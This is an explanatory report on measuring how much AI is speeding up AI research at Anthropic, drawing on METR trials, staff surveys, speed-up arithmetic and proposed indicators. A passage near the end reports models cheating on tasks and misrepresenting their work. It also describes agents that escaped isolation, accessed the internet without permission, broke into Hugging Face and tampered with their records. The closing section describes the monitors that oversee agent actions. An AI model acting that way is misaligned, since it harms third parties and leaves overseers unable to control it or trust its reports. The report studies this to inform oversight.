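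Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. These results suggest that Claude's judgement is improving, but they don't show that it is better than that of Anthropic's researchers.

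### Why more code is not the same as faster research

Suppose coding takes up half of a research project, and AI makes it instant. The other half takes as long as before, so the project goes at most twice as fast. In general, if coding is a fraction p of the work and becomes s times as fast, the whole project becomes

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

times as fast.

| Coding's share of the work | Coding 2 times as fast | 8 times as fast | Instant |
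|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5 |

Anthropic has already run into this limit. Its engineers produced code so quickly that human review became the bottleneck. Staff now have far more ideas and tools than the company can follow up on.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. The company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR researcher Kwa argued in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (2026) that the figure still implies, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher achieves, though others at METR disagreed.

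A reader commenting on Kwa's article pointed out that if coding used to take half the time, and every piece of research needs a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would only double the amount of code, because people would have time for only twice as much research. An eightfold increase means something else has changed. Engineers may be using code to replace other kinds of work, which would support Kwa, or they may be writing a lot of code that wasn't worth writing before. Another commenter described a team that now tests more product ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as it used to.

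Anthropic gives an example of the second kind. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes are useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of research time, because nobody would have spent four years on them.

### Randomised trials

The most rigorous way to measure the effect of AI is to randomize its use. METR did this between February and June 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

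METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. They worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

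Both results of the second trial are compatible with no effect, and METR thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30–50% held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore lost many of the developers and tasks that AI helps most. Timing was also unreliable because some developers worked on something else while their agents were running.

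Even at the favourable end of the interval for returning developers, taking 38% less time per task makes work only about 1.6 times as fast. That is far less than the gains that AI companies' staff report, but the trial ended before the strongest models of 2026 came out and did not include AI researchers, so it can't show how much Anthropic gains from its own models. The first trial is still a good warning that a tool can seem helpful while wasting time.

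### What staff believe

In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

METR (2026), a survey published that May, found that answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. At the median, respondents reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but said AI made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial. Respondents also thought, looking back, that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown among experienced developers.

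Anthropic had used an earlier staff survey as evidence that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

The trend in these reports may be more informative than the individual figures. In a forum post, wunan quotes a median gain of 2 times among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The figure was 4 times in the March poll and about 12 times in informal reports from Anthropic's staff by November 2026. If people exaggerate by a similar factor each time, the benefit has grown quickly. But the three groups were different, and staff who expect AI to speed up may be more inclined to report that it has.

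### METR's assessment of Anthropic

To get beyond self-reports, METR sent staff into Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and estimated that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time researchers held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR, though it supplied free use of its models.

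The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make Anthropic's later progress look faster than it was, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. The first explanation would weaken the result considerably, and the public data don't rule it out.

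The acceleration is also hard to see in released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. The case for a faster rate depends on models Anthropic had not released.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence because it might help competitors, and METR reports that even people who saw this evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

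Anthropic's statements are more cautious than one might expect from a company with a commercial interest in AI. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and noted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

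The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

### How much faster the researchers must be

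The AI Futures Project's estimate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration builds on METR's work, so the two should not count as separate measurements. One can get almost the same number by taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

If the true acceleration is a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, AI's contribution falls to a factor of about 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

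In Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the forecaster argues that a doubling of overall progress requires a far larger change in the work of the researchers, for three reasons:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total.
2. Better software requires both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to become more productive by the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
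3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the gain has to be larger still, perhaps 10 times.

A tenfold gain means each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would duplicate one another's work and have to wait for one another. Cotra notes that the result is surprisingly close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report, though she considers it very uncertain.

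The same argument also works in reverse. If the true gain in labour is 3 times, software improves √3, or about 1.7, times as fast. If software and training compute previously contributed equally, overall progress becomes (1.7 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 1.4, times as fast, which matches METR's figure for all developers. So someone who doubts the staff's reports has a consistent reason to doubt the doubling too.

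If AI has sped up overall progress 1.7 times, software must be improving about 2.4 times as fast, which is more than the doubling Shulman had in mind for his test. If AI has sped up overall progress only 1.3 times, software is improving about 1.6 times as fast. That is less than a doubling, so AI still contributes less than the human staff.

### What AI still gets wrong

Fast progress at Anthropic does not mean that AI can run the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems, taken from the company's own research, that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. These failures matter because a researcher who can't find out why an experiment failed can't learn much from it.

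Models also cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. This slows research, because a false result can mislead later experiments, and checking every result takes up the human time that AI was supposed to save. The most serious case that Chan and colleagues describe involved about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation. They coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with their own records. The agents were clearly capable, but a company can't leave agents that behave this way to develop its next model unsupervised.

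Benchmarks can also exaggerate how useful AI is. SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report and checks whether its repair passes the project's tests. The best scores rose from a few per cent to nearly the maximum in two years. Chan and colleagues cite a March 2026 study by Whitfill and others, which found that the projects would not accept many of the repairs that passed the tests. A repair can pass and still be hard for the next programmer to understand. That gap may be closing, since many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

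### Distance from a self-sustaining loop

Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from AI have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it. They base this on the July 2026 calculation by Cunningham and colleagues.

A company can be well below that level and still progress twice as fast as it used to. In the July calculation, doubling software efficiency raises research productivity about 1.5 times, but it would have to rise 1.9 times for the next doubling to take no longer than the last. Without more staff or chips, the next doubling would therefore take about 1.27 times as long. Anthropic avoids this slowdown partly by continuing to grow.

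The July figures may already be too low. If Anthropic's researchers have become about 10 times as productive, the loop is stronger than Cunningham and colleagues estimated. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the details about bottlenecks, which outsiders would most need to judge such an extrapolation.

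Mowshowitz also quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation figures, which suggests that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes the remaining tasks are about as easy to hand over as the first 26%. But companies usually automate the easiest work first, and the share with no human involvement was still zero in August.

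### Indicators to watch

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, published in March 2026, proposes measurements that would make these disputes easier to settle. Its recommendations to companies, governments and outside researchers cover eleven indicators.

| Indicator | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Whether AI could take over the work |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | How much AI really helps |
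| Staff surveys | Where researchers think AI helps, including in safety work |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether people still make the important choices |
| How researchers spend their time | Which work has passed to AI |
| Retrospective checks of oversight | How many errors got past reviewers |
| Incidents of AI subverting its instructions | Whether companies can trust automated research |
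| Number of researchers | Whether AI is replacing staff |
| Distribution of computing power | How much goes to experiments, training and AI workers |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether money is moving from people to machines |
| Lists of what AI is permitted to do | How much AI can do without asking |

Chan and colleagues recommend using several indicators together, because any one of them can be misleading on its own. For example, if AI makes more high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either change alone. Companies could report commercially sensitive figures to governments confidentially.

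Anthropic adopted part of this approach in September 2026. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports on AI's share of research, the oversight of Anthropic's agents, and the use of its computing power. In August, the agents took more than a billion actions, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. A second monitor flags about 100,000 records a week for closer examination, and people review about 50 of them.

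Outsiders can't yet verify most of this. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion. Anthropic has since said it will give evaluators from several organisations lasting access to its internal data, comparable to the access its own risk teams have.
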